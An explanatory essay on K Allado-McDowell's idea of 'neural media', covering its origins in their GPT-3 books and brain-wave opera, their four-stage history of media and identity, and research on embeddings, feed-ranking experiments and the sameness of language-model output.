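# K Allado-McDowell's concept of neural media

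## What "neural media" means and where the idea was presented

"Neural media" is the name that the writer, artist and musician K Allado-McDowell (who uses they/them pronouns) gives to artificial intelligence (AI) considered as a medium, alongside radio, television and the internet. Neural media sense the people who use them, build a mathematical model of those people and generate content in response. Allado-McDowell first published the idea in 2023 and has since developed it in essays, talks and interviews. They argue that neural media change how people attend to the world and understand themselves, as television and social media did earlier, and that designers should keep those effects in mind. The argument belongs to media theory, but much of its vocabulary comes from machine learning, the branch of computing in which software learns patterns from data.

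### A term wider than AI

In the essay *Am I Slop? Am I Agentic? Am I Earth?*, Allado-McDowell (2025) presents neural media as a category that includes AI and "also includes any medium that incorporates neural structures, such as brain-computer interfaces". A brain-computer interface is a device that records activity in the nervous system, often through electrodes on the scalp, and sends the signal to a computer. "Neural" therefore covers both living nerve cells and the mathematical imitations of them that current AI runs on. The category would include a chatbot, which has no connection to anyone's brain, as well as a headset that dims a lamp when its wearer relaxes, even if the headset used no AI.

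The term is broad because of how it originated. In *On Neural Media*, a talk in San Francisco, Allado-McDowell (2025) traced the name to an opera they made while also running a neuroscience study. The production used brain waves to control AI-generated visuals. "AI" described only half of that arrangement, so they looked for a word that also covered brain sensing.

The opera was *Song of the Ambassadors*, performed at Lincoln Center in New York on 25 October 2022, according to composer Derrick Skye's own listing, *Song of the Ambassadors* (2022). Allado-McDowell had written the text with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The visuals combined images by the digital artist Refik Anadol with brain-wave data from Shanta Thake, Lincoln Center's chief artistic officer. In the talk, Allado-McDowell dated the opera to 2020, which looks like a slip unless they meant the year work on it began. Cornelius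 (2025), in the New York Times profile *K Allado-McDowell*, also puts the Lincoln Center showing in 2022, and 2020 is the year of the book Allado-McDowell had just mentioned. *K Allado-Mcdowell*, a short biography from the Center for Book Arts, calls the event a premiere, but Cornelius's word, "preview", fits better because Skye billed the piece as an opera in development.

In practice, the narrower sense is more common. *Designing Neural Media*, Allado-McDowell's first essay on the subject, refers to "AI, or what we might call neural media", as if they were the same. Most of the cases Allado-McDowell has discussed since, such as credit scores, social media feeds and chatbots, involve machine learning but not brain sensors. The term can usually be understood as AI seen as a medium, together with the sensors that supply it with data about people. Allado-McDowell's hosts at the Long Now Foundation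 used it more broadly in their introduction to the talk, counting human brains as neural media too. That definition would include almost any human communication, so the term would no longer identify anything new.

### The work behind the idea

Allado-McDowell came to AI research as a user-experience engineer, designing and coding the parts of software that people interact with. In 2015 an image named trippysquirrel.jpg leaked from an internal Google social network onto Reddit. It showed a squirrel merging into a dog and a slug, with eyes in the wrong places. Allado-McDowell calls it "more or less" the first AI-generated image, then narrows the claim to the first that a wide public saw and understood. Only the narrower claim is defensible, because researchers had published pictures of faces and handwritten digits generated by neural networks the year before.

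The image led to Artists + Machine Intelligence, a Google program that Allado-McDowell established in 2015 and led or co-led for eight years. The program brought in artists and philosophers to work with the company's researchers and funded art, well before image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney became available to the public.

They then wrote three books with GPT-3, which Gropius Bau's *K Allado-McDowell* (2023) lists: *Pharmako-AI* (2020), *Amor Cringe* (2022) and *Air Age Blueprint* (2023). In the Gropius Bau podcast interview *AI All Around Us*, Allado-McDowell explained how they made *Pharmako-AI*. They wrote a passage, gave it to the model as a prompt and generated continuations until one seemed worth keeping. They changed nothing afterward, so that the book reads "almost like a tape recording of a conversation". Allado-McDowell's words are in bold and the model's are in regular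 type. *Amor Cringe* doesn't mark the difference, so readers can't tell from the page who wrote what.

When the model finished a story alone, it wrote whatever was most like existing stories, an observation that carries over from this practice into the theory. Allado-McDowell got around this by taking turns with the model sentence by sentence, or by raising its "temperature", a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often. They later complained that default AI output is bland.

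### Essays and talks, 2023 to 2025

The Gropius Bau, an exhibition hall in Berlin, made Allado-McDowell its first Writer in Residence in 2023, for a three-month collaboration with its online journal. The essay *Designing Neural Media* came out of the residency. HOLO's *K Allado McDowell Contemplates Neural Media* (2023), a notice dated 28 September, describes it as the first of three essays and highlights its call for a concerted effort to design such media. Allado-McDowell also gave a lecture with the same title as the essay, which covered how AI reflects and shapes human subjectivity and what that means for design. The podcast interview belongs to the same programme.

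Another essay for the journal, "Neural Interpellation", followed in 2024, as did a conversation of about 75 minutes on the podcast New Models. *NM 76* (New Models, 2024) describes neural media as growing out of network media (the internet and social media) in the mid-2010s, as people began to deal with AI more often. New Models released the episode to subscribers on 19 March 2024 and, according to its later listing, *Unlocked* (2024), to everyone else on 2 March 2025.

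By then Allado-McDowell had produced the two fullest statements of the idea, both for the Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking. The essay *Am I Slop?* appeared on 19 February 2025, and they gave the talk at the Cowell Theater on 25 February. In 2023 they had compared AI only with broadcast and network media; the 2025 version adds immersive media, such as surround exhibitions and virtual reality, between the two. The essay also emphasises "embedded identity" more, their term for a sense of self shaped by where AI systems place a person.

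These two pieces appear to be the latest full presentation of the concept. Allado-McDowell's next major public work, the exhibition *The Known Lost*, ran at the Swiss Institute in New York from 7 May to 7 September 2025. It used AI-generated images of an imagined memorial to extinct species and was about extinction rather than media theory.

Others have taken up the term only modestly. The Long Now Foundation made it one of the three core frames for its talks. *Interface After AI* (Alonso Trillo and Poliks, 2025), a peer-reviewed article in the Orpheus Institute's journal ECHO, mentions the "many-to-many" configurations of neural media and cites Allado-McDowell, but does not examine the concept. The 2023 essay had used "many to many" to describe network media.

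### Neural networks that recognise and neural networks that produce

A neural network is a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. During training, software runs examples through the network, compares the output with the desired output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the weights hold what the network has learned from the data. Allado-McDowell calls such networks "cartoon-like abstractions" of brain tissue, so the word "neural" applies only loosely.

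Neural networks are older than the machines that made them practical. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and his colleague Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and in 1948 Alan Turing described a network whose connections training could modify. In the Long Now talk, Allado-McDowell also credited Turing with the perceptron, an early network that learned to classify its inputs, but it was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt who developed it, publishing it in 1958, four years after Turing's death. The 2023 essay gives the correct history, and the error does not affect the theory. The "deep" in "deep learning" refers to a network's many layers. Such networks became practical only with graphics processors, chips that manufacturers first built for video games but that also suit this kind of arithmetic.

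Much of the AI of the 2010s was perceptual, meaning that it took in a photograph, a voice or a person's way of walking and returned a label. Given a photograph of an orange, the first layers of the network respond to simple patterns, later layers respond to combinations of those patterns, and the last layer returns the word "orange". Generative AI instead takes in a prompt and produces a text, a picture or a piece of music.

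The trippysquirrel picture shows how closely perception and generation are related. The researchers took a network that recognised images and ran it in reverse. They left the weights alone and changed the picture step by step to strengthen whatever the network faintly detected in it. A patch of fur that looked slightly like an eye became an eye. Today's chatbots both perceive and generate, since they have to interpret what a user types or shows them before they can answer. Allado-McDowell's account of neural media depends on this pairing, in which the perceptual side models the user and the generative side responds to that model. Allado-McDowell also calls everything that generative systems produce "hallucinated", as recorded in Gropius Bau's podcast, including the true statements, although in everyday usage the word refers only to false ones.

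### High-dimensionality

Something is high-dimensional if it takes many numbers to describe, each number being one dimension. Allado-McDowell regards high dimensionality as the underlying property that gives neural networks their abilities, and expects it to influence society as the one-to-many structure of broadcasting did.

Allado-McDowell's first example is a house. A visitor can walk around inside it in three dimensions, a drawing reduces it to two, and its sale price reduces it to a single number. Each step makes the house easier to compare with others but loses more of what it is like to live there. The step to a price differs in kind from the step to a drawing, because no one could work out the price from the drawing alone. By contrast, an estate agent who records price, floor area, age and distance to the nearest station describes the house as a point in four dimensions, and forty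 such facts would make it a point in forty. No one can picture a forty-dimensional space, but the arithmetic is the same in any number of dimensions. In the talk, Allado-McDowell repeats a joke, attributed with a "maybe" to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that specialists look at a cube and shout "17" at it.

The second example is a picture of two pixels by two. Four numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, can represent every picture of that size in shades of grey. Further layers of the network add dimensions that stand for recurring patterns, or "features". Suppose 1 means bright and 0 means dark, and a unit adds the two top pixels and subtracts the two bottom ones. A bright top over a dark bottom gives 2, an evenly bright picture gives 0, and a dark top over a bright bottom gives −2, so the unit detects a horizontal edge. In a real network, training finds the weights (here 1 and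 −1), and many layers of such detectors combine to detect eyes, hands and buildings.

Allado-McDowell also draws a social lesson from the mathematics, suggesting in the podcast that a model of gender with many properties gives people more room than a binary one. The suggestion has some merit, since more dimensions give people more positions to occupy. But it conflates the number of dimensions with the number of values each one can take. "Binary" refers only to the number of values, so ten yes-or-no questions already make ten dimensions and 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Many dimensions can also still be reduced to a binary result, as when a bank turns thousands of numbers about an applicant into a yes or a no.

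### Embeddings and latent space

An embedding is a list of numbers that gives the position of an item or person in a space that a model has learned, called the latent (hidden) space. Nearness in this space represents similarity. Allado-McDowell pictures the space as a landscape in which clusters of similar examples form valleys.

A small invented case shows the principle. Three people listen to three kinds of music, and a list records how many hours each of them spends on each kind in a week. Listener A has (5, 1, 0), listener B has (4, 2, 0) and listener C has (0, 1, 6). To get the distance between two listeners, take the difference in each position, square it, add the squares and take the square root:

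- A to B: √(1² + 1² + 0²) = √2, or about 1.4
- A to C: √(5² + 0² + 6²) = √61, or about 7.8

A and B are close, so a recommendation system would offer A the songs that B plays, not the ones that C plays. The system doesn't need information about why A and B have similar taste.

The result depends on how engineers choose to measure nearness. A listener D with exactly A's taste but twice the listening time would be at (10, 2, 0). The same calculation puts D about 5.1 away from A, much further than B. Many systems instead compare the direction of the lists, and by that measure A and D are identical.

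The example is unrealistic because its three numbers have names, since somebody decided in advance to count hours of three kinds of music. A learned embedding may have hundreds of numbers or more, and training sets them all, for instance by moving listeners closer together when they play the same songs. The axes usually have no names. An engineer can see that two people lie near each other without knowing what the 212th number in either list refers to. By searching the space, researchers can sometimes find a direction that follows a recognisable trait, such as age or a liking for jazz.

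## Four kinds of media and the identities they are said to produce

Allado-McDowell sorts the media of the past century into four types, and embeddings belong to the latest. For each type, Allado-McDowell asks what kind of space it creates, what fills that space and what sense of self it encourages. *Neural Media*, the opening part of the essay *Am I Slop?* (Allado-McDowell, 2025), credits the scheme to an earlier essay, probably "Neural Interpellation" from 2024. In the talk of the same month, Allado-McDowell added dates and explained the terms.

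| Type | Period | Space | Content | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast media | 1920–1950 | Centralized | Programmatic | Demographic |
| Immersive media | 1950–1980 | Distributed | Experiential | Self-constructed |
| Network media | 1980–2010 | Circulatory | Memetic | Fractal |
| Neural media | From 2010 | High-dimensional | Hallucinated | Embedded |

Each period covers the 30 years in which a medium grows from birth to maturity, before it becomes dominant. By this reckoning, television became dominant in 1950, just as immersive media began to grow.

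Broadcasting was centralized in that households gathered around one set and, in the United States, three networks controlled most of what it showed. "Programmatic" refers to the schedule of programmes and its stock figures, such as the wisecracking late-night host and the authoritative news anchor. A demographic identity is membership of a broad group that advertisers want to reach, such as adults aged 18 to 49. Allado-McDowell argues that viewers learned from programmes what was normal for people like them, and links the prestige of the nuclear family in those years to the families on screen. Censuses had sorted people by age and sex long before radio, so broadcasters didn't invent such categories, though they may well have strengthened them.

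Immersive media surround the visitor, so there is no single point to face. The content is the experience of moving through the space, and visitors construct an identity by choosing what to attend to. Allado-McDowell's examples include the light shows of the 1960s, Allan Kaprow's car-tyre artwork *Yard*, and the Burning Man festival, where people may go by a new name. Virtual reality also belongs here, as a dome worn on the face.

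Network media are circulatory because their users pass things on as well as receive them. "Memetic" comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins's word "meme", which covers anything people copy from one another, including habits, ideas and jokes. A fractal is a shape that shows more detail the closer one looks. Allado-McDowell applies the word metaphorically to online political identities, which divide into far more variants than a two-party system can hold, and to the people who drift between them, sometimes becoming radicals and then changing sides. Allado-McDowell offers no way to measure how fractal an identity is.

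In neural media, the space is the latent space and the identity is a position within it. The content is "hallucinated" even when it is true, because a generative model produces true and false answers by the same process. A broadcaster sends everybody the same recording and network users copy a meme, whereas a generative model can make something new for each request. But Allado-McDowell also counts the recommendation systems of the 2010s as early neural media, and those systems mostly selected posts, films and songs that people had made, so neural media had little hallucinated content for much of its first decade.

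### The loop between a medium and its audience

In Allado-McDowell's account, media shape identity through a feedback loop. A company measures its audience, builds a model of it and uses the model to decide what to make or show. The content influences the audience, and the company measures again.

Allado-McDowell's history of the loop starts with Nielsen, an American market research firm, and its Audimeter, a device inside a radio or television that recorded when the set was on and which channel it was receiving. Households also filled in diaries of what they watched. In the essay, Allado-McDowell writes that broadcasters used devices like the Audimeter to measure demographics, but the device couldn't record who was watching. That information had to come from the diaries and other surveys. The talk dates Nielsen's audience research from 1923, the year Arthur Nielsen founded the firm. Its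 national radio ratings began only in 1942, near the end of the broadcast period, although other researchers had been polling listeners by telephone since 1930.

The loop was slow and worked only on groups. If diaries showed that many women under 50 watched in the afternoon, a network could commission a serial for them and sell the breaks to soap manufacturers, but every woman in the group saw the same serial. With web analytics, a website could log which pages a particular browser opened and for how long, and its owners could change a headline the same day. In the 2010s, social media companies replaced chronological feeds with feeds ranked by machine learning. Such a system can give each user an embedding, rank items by how well they match it, and revise the embedding after every view. With generative AI, a company can also generate items to fit each user. Allado-McDowell describes this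 progression as one of "increasing fidelity and resolution", both in detail and in time.

This is the best-supported part of the scheme, because companies routinely measure and model audiences, and now do so in more detail than before. It is much harder to show that the content then shapes people's identities. Ratings and clicks record what people watched. To find out whether watching changed how they saw themselves, a researcher would have to ask them, ideally before and after the medium arrived, and compare their answers with those of people who had gone without it.

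### What the scheme takes from McLuhan

The idea that each kind of media absorbs the one before it comes from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who wrote in 1964 that "the content of any medium is always another medium". His examples were speech as the content of writing and writing as the content of print. In Allado-McDowell's history, film and broadcast images end up on the walls of immersive environments, and computer networks then spread those environments across everyone's devices. Patrick Dowd, who interviewed Allado-McDowell after the talk, added the next step by pointing out that people trained current AI largely on what others had put online.

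In the talk, Allado-McDowell slightly misquotes McLuhan, saying that the content of every medium is the *previous* medium, where McLuhan wrote "another medium". This turns an observation that media contain other media into a rule that each contains the one just before it. A social media feed contains photographs, print, recorded music and television, which fits McLuhan's sentence but not Allado-McDowell's version.

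### The Committee for National Morale and the "surround"

The row on immersive media is based on *The Democratic Surround* (2013), a history by Stanford communication professor Fred Turner. In the introduction, Turner writes that most American analysts in the late 1930s thought mass media tended to produce authoritarian people. Some believed that broadcast sounds and images reached the unconscious and left audiences unable to reason. Others blamed the one-to-many structure itself, because they thought millions of people attending to one source were already practising the psychology of a fascist crowd. American leaders wanted to unite the country against Germany, but these theories made them fear that mass propaganda would make Americans more like Germans.

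Allado-McDowell says that the Roosevelt administration formed the Committee for National Morale, but according to Turner's *Machine Politics* (2019), Arthur Upham Pope, a historian of Persian art, founded it in the summer of 1940, and it later advised the administration. Its members included the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson and the psychologist Gordon Allport. They wanted to protect what they called the democratic personality, meaning a person who could reason independently, feel for others and cooperate without losing their individuality in a mass. For that they favoured environments with many images and sources of sound, which Turner calls "surrounds", where people could walk at their own pace and decide what mattered to them. The Committee's members were mostly writers and couldn't build a surround themselves, but artists from the Bauhaus, the German school of art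 and design, had fled to the United States and had the skills to do it.

Allado-McDowell's chief wartime example is *Airways to Peace*, an exhibition designed by Herbert Bayer, formerly of the Bauhaus, which opened at New York's Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) on 2 July 1943. MoMA's press release, *Airways to Peace Exhibition with Text by Wendell L. Willkie* (1943), describes a globe 15 feet across that visitors could enter. From inside, they saw how closely Europe, Asia and North America cluster around the North Pole and which air routes connected them. In the wall text, Willkie, the Republican candidate for president in 1940, called for planning peace "on a world basis". Allado-McDowell finds a tension between the hope of global peace and the suggestion that somebody would have to enforce it from the air. The list of lenders supports this reading, since it includes the US Army, the US Navy,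 Pan American Airways and United Aircraft.

*Airways to Peace* is a weaker example of visitors constructing their own identities. MoMA's release described the exhibits as "installed in dramatic sequence", with Willkie's text as a running commentary, so visitors met one man's argument in a planned order. The release also doesn't mention the Committee. Turner's main wartime example is *Road to Victory*, which Bayer and the photographer Edward Steichen had made for the same museum a year earlier. They placed photographs of every size at all heights, from the visitor's feet to overhead, and reviewers praised the result for not dictating to people. But Bayer and Steichen had chosen every picture, and Turner sees this as a "managerial" form of control, in which people choose freely "but only from a menu written by experts".

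The feedback loop is also missing from immersive media. *Airways to Peace* had an automatic question-and-answer machine that visitors could use to test what they had learned, but MoMA presents it as a service to them and mentions no plan to collect the answers or adjust the exhibition. Allado-McDowell describes no other audience measurement for immersive media, so the mechanism meant to explain how media shape identity covers only three of the four types.

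"Self-constructed" is therefore best read as a description of what the designers hoped for. Turner writes that visitors would "in theory" combine what they saw into experiences of their own, but he reports only critics' praise from the time, not a study of visitors. In his later essay, he traces the Committee's faith in decentralised communication through the 1960s counterculture to the founders of social media, and argues that authoritarian movements then used those networks very effectively. If a many-to-many medium can serve both liberals and authoritarians, its structure alone can't determine what kind of person it produces. Ownership, funding and law must account for part of the result.

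### The 30-year periods and the "halfway" claim

In the talk, Allado-McDowell called this classification "a kind of artificial framework" and "my little scheme", and stressed that the types grow out of one another without clean breaks. The considerable overlap between them is therefore not in itself an objection. *Road to Victory* and *Airways to Peace* both fall inside the broadcast period. Allado-McDowell begins their account of network media with the engineer Doug Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of networked computing, twelve years before the network period starts.

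The claim of dominance is harder to support. Only about 9 percent of American homes had a television in 1950, the year it supposedly became the dominant medium, compared with nearly 90 percent in 1960. Immersive media fit even less well. According to Turner's *The Family of Man and the Politics of Attention*, Steichen's photography exhibition *The Family of Man* drew more than a quarter of a million people to MoMA in the early spring of 1955. That was a huge audience for a museum but a small one for television, and neither the talk nor the essay shows that exhibitions and light shows had overtaken television by the 1980s, when immersive media are supposed to have been dominant.

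Allado-McDowell draws a practical conclusion from the dates. If neural media began in 2010 and take 30 years to mature, then in 2025 they were halfway there and "still relatively malleable". The halfway point depends on two numbers that Allado-McDowell chose. With the mid-2010s start that New Models gave, it would move to about 2030.

Even if the dates are right, a medium may no longer be easy to change at its halfway point. Broadcasting reached that point in 1935. Congress had passed the Communications Act the year before, after the Senate rejected a proposal to reserve a quarter of radio channels for non-profit stations, and American radio remained mainly commercial. Network media reached it in 1995, by which time websites had begun to sell banner advertisements, the start of the business that later paid for social media. In both cases the way of funding the medium was taking hold by the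 middle of the period, although much else went on changing. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that 15 years may be late to influence who pays for a medium and what they want in return. A stronger argument that neural media can still be changed would depend less on dates than on whether companies are still changing how their AI products work and earn money, and whether governments are still deciding what to require of them.

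### Studies of the internet and smartphones

In the 2023 essay, Allado-McDowell cites two empirical studies to support the claim that media affect their users. Between them, the studies measured wellbeing, social contact and reading, but not identity.

The older one is *Internet Paradox* (1998), by Kraut, Patterson, Lundmark and colleagues, who followed 169 people in 73 households through their first one to two years online. People who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, had somewhat smaller social circles and reported more loneliness and depression. The study had no comparison group of households without the internet, so it couldn't rule out other causes. Allado-McDowell cites it for these findings and for the claim that television may have reduced social participation, though the study collected no data on this.

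Kraut, Kiesler, Boneva and colleagues revised their earlier conclusion in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002). They followed up with 208 of the original participants after three years and found that the negative effects had largely disappeared. They also studied 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In that sample, internet use was generally associated with more social involvement and better wellbeing, though introverts and people with little social support did worse. The 2023 essay leaves out this follow-up.

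Allado-McDowell uses the other study to support a list of harms to people who grow up with social media: depression, anxiety, altered posture, restricted breathing and poorer reading comprehension. In *Reading on a Smartphone Affects Sigh Generation, Brain Activity, and Comprehension* (2022), Honma, Masaoka, Iizuka and colleagues had 34 healthy people read on a phone and on paper. On the phone they understood less, sighed less often and showed more activity in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. Their normal breathing didn't change, so "restricted breathing" overstates the result. The participants also took only a short reading test and weren't using social media, so the study can't show what years of social media do to a child.

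Later research on young people and social media is far more extensive but doesn't settle the matter. In *Social Media Use and Its Impact on Adolescent Mental Health* (2022), Valkenburg, Meier and Beyens compared 25 reviews of the evidence. Most reviewers called the association between social media use and mental health weak or inconsistent, while a few considered it substantial and harmful.

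## How AI systems place people in a statistical space and reflect them back

Lenders, insurers and recommendation systems predict what a person will do by comparing them with many other people. In Allado-McDowell's account, embedded identity develops through repeated predictions of this kind. Allado-McDowell writes that neural media reinforce identities "as they are perceived by machines", just as television reinforced demographic identities.

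### From data to self-image

Applied to one person, the feedback loop between a medium and its audience has four steps. A company collects data about a person, a model turns the data into a position or a score, and the company or one of its customers acts on the result. The person then notices what has happened and adopts the system's view, resists it or tries to game it, which produces new data. Allado-McDowell's cases fit this pattern, although they don't spell out every step:

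| Case | Data | Model's output | Consequence | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Debts and payments | Credit score | Access to a loan or a home | Pay off a card before applying |
| Car insurance | Speed and braking | Accident risk | Higher or lower premium | Brake more gently |
| Social media | Views, likes and follows | Ranking of posts | What the user sees, and who sees the user | Hide unwanted posts |
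| Dating app | Profile and choices | Predicted matches | Who sees the profile | Change the photographs |
| Wearable sensor | Pulse, sleep and steps | Health scores | Advice to rest or exercise | Follow the advice, or take the device off |

In the talk, Allado-McDowell compared this situation to an ecosystem in which animals survive by disguising themselves. People who know how a system perceives them can also mislead it.

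Credit scoring is a weaker example than it looks, because the American company Fair Isaac introduced its general credit score in 1989, long before lenders used neural networks. The score is also a single number, so it is more like the house price in Allado-McDowell's example than a point in a latent space. When a company uses embeddings, its customers see only a feed, a price or a refusal, and have to guess how the system has classified them.

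Some people don't know that a model has scored them. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that General Motors had sold data about drivers' behaviour without their informed consent, and that insurers had used reports based on it to set rates. A driver in that position may pay more without learning that a model had rated them a bad risk, so the score gives them no new picture of themselves.

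Allado-McDowell does not separate these two kinds of effect, writing that the material consequences "inevitably influence my sense of self". The material effects are easy to believe, since lenders and insurers use scores to decide whom to accept and what to charge, but the effect on a person's sense of self needs separate evidence.

Allado-McDowell's evidence includes how people talk about themselves. Dating app users say they are in the top 20 percent for height, and fans of personality tests say their type makes up 2 percent of the population. Wearers of the Oura Ring, which tracks sleep and heart rate, can compare their bodies with those of more and less active people. These examples show that many people like to describe themselves statistically, but not that AI is the reason, because personality types and height percentiles are older than machine learning. The examples also place people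 on named scales, which an embedding doesn't do.

### Experiments with social media feeds

Feeds offer a better test, because researchers can change some people's feeds and not others'. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent each feed to a language model to detect hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension changed nothing for three days. For the next week, it moved posts with this content down for some participants and added more of them for others.

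Piccardi and colleagues then asked how warmly participants felt toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 points warmer, and people who saw more felt 2.48 points colder. The researchers equate the size of each change with about three years' growth in partisan hostility in the United States. But the confidence intervals were wide, running from 0.15 to 4.06 points for the warmer group. About three quarters of participants hadn't noticed any change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

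*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on the same platform, in which 4,965 American users were assigned to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected partisanship or feelings about the opposing party.

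The two studies may have reached different results on partisan feeling because they changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts specifically, whereas Gauthier and colleagues switched people between two whole feeds. Gauthier and colleagues also found a mechanism very like Allado-McDowell's loop. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so the algorithm's earlier selections became part of the users' own choices.

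Both experiments support the claim that ranking can change attitudes. Neither measured self-image in general, and the outcome closest to identity, whether people called themselves Democrats or Republicans, didn't change. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions. One of the researchers told PsyPost (2026) that the effects were small by the usual standards but appeared after only seven weeks. Years of exposure could have larger effects, but a seven-week experiment can't establish that.

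### People who see an AI's description of them

A few small studies look more directly at how people see themselves. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants rated their own traits and then saw the ratings that an AI system had inferred from records of their behaviour at work. In 99 of 411 evaluations, they looked for a middle ground between the two ratings. One participant rated themselves 1 out of 5 for ingratiation, which they understood as sycophancy, while the AI rated them 4. After seeing examples of their routine compliments, they settled on 2 to 3. Another was surprised to learn that they made colleagues laugh.

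These participants took the machine's assessment into account without fully accepting it. But they were shown evidence and a researcher asked them to think about it, which is more than people refused a loan usually get. A rating changed during a study session also may not last.

*Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied AI that retells users' personal stories more constructively, a technique borrowed from therapy. Users thought of the AI as a mirror, another self or a separate social actor, depending on how much they recognised themselves in its version. When the resemblance was strong, the retelling felt affirming. The effect of an AI's description therefore seems to depend on whether people find it plausible, which makes the word "inevitably" too strong. Allado-McDowell allows for this elsewhere in the essay by defining agency as the ability to construct oneself "despite, against, or alongside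 one's embedding".

### AI slop and the middle of the distribution

The slang word "mid" began as a grade of cannabis, neither strong nor weak, and now means mediocre. Allado-McDowell sees it as the way people express their unease about being statistically average, and sees AI slop as the clearest embodiment of mid. They also explain slop technically, saying it "originates at the center of a bell curve". A bell curve, or normal distribution, is symmetrical, so its mean (the average) and mode (the most common value) are the same, but the two differ in a language model's choice of words.

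A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature. Suppose that there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. Other temperatures change the balance:

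| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature favours the most probable token, which is a mode. Words have no mean, since nothing lies halfway between "tea" and "coffee", so the essay is inaccurate when it says that language models generate content "at the mean". Allado-McDowell had been more accurate in 2023, when they said on the Gropius Bau podcast that a model generally gives "the most likely outcome". They also observed that leading models all name roughly the same blue as a favourite colour. This fits a mode, because an average of everyone's favourite colours would probably be a muddy brown or grey.

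The essay wrongly attributes the look of early art made with generative adversarial networks (GANs) to variational autoencoders (VAEs), which it calls "variable auto-encoders" and describes as forcing datasets into a normal distribution. A VAE has one network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and another that rebuilds the picture from the code. Training pulls the codes, not the dataset, toward a normal distribution, so that a code drawn at random from that distribution will give a plausible picture. VAE training can't explain the look of GAN art because a GAN is a different architecture, in which one network makes pictures from random numbers while another tries to tell them from real ones.

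Random codes almost always fall far from the centre of the bell curve. If a code has 512 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average squared distance from the centre is 512. The typical distance is the square root of that, about 22.6, and nearly all codes lie at a distance between 20 and 25. The centre is the most likely point, but so little space surrounds it that almost no samples land there.

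The intuition is still partly right. VAEs often make blurry pictures because their usual training favors averaging when a detail is uncertain. Some GANs also have a setting that moves codes toward the average, which makes faces more regular and more alike. But these effects don't explain the Facebook slop that Allado-McDowell shows, with its huge piles of babies and surplus of uniforms, because few photographs look like that. Allado-McDowell suggests that such pictures are aimed at the middle of the American audience, and the people who run the accounts may well have learned which subjects get attention. If so, the sameness comes from what those people ask for as much as from the model.

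### How similar model outputs are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are. They gave the models 100 open-ended requests taken from real use, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They then compared the embeddings of the answers on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same motto, word for word.

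Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to one request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. In pairs of answers with different ideas, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs of the original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remained.

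For their critique, Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Other answers included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study offers a reliable set of human answers for comparison, so the results show that the models repeat themselves but not whether they do so more than people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers in a small pilot but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

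Jiang and colleagues left the cause open, but other research points to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In one common method, people compare two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that raters systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias, so the model learns to give typical answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also traces the loss of variety to this stage.

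*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that training on example answers preserves variety and that training on preferences then reduces it. After the full process, 40 to 79 percent of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, drew answers that all had the same meaning. Some agreement is desirable on factual questions, but the loss of variety is less welcome in fiction, where each model tends to reuse certain names, such as "Elara" in stories by Google's Gemma.

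This explanation reverses part of Allado-McDowell's. They write that "base models", meaning models before this later training, are built to be mid, but the evidence suggests that base models' output is more varied. This fits Allado-McDowell's own experience of writing *Pharmako-AI* with the original GPT-3, a base model, and later finding ChatGPT "much more constrained". The later training also limits how much raising the temperature can vary the output. If training has pushed the probability of one token to 0.999, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers it only to about 0.97.

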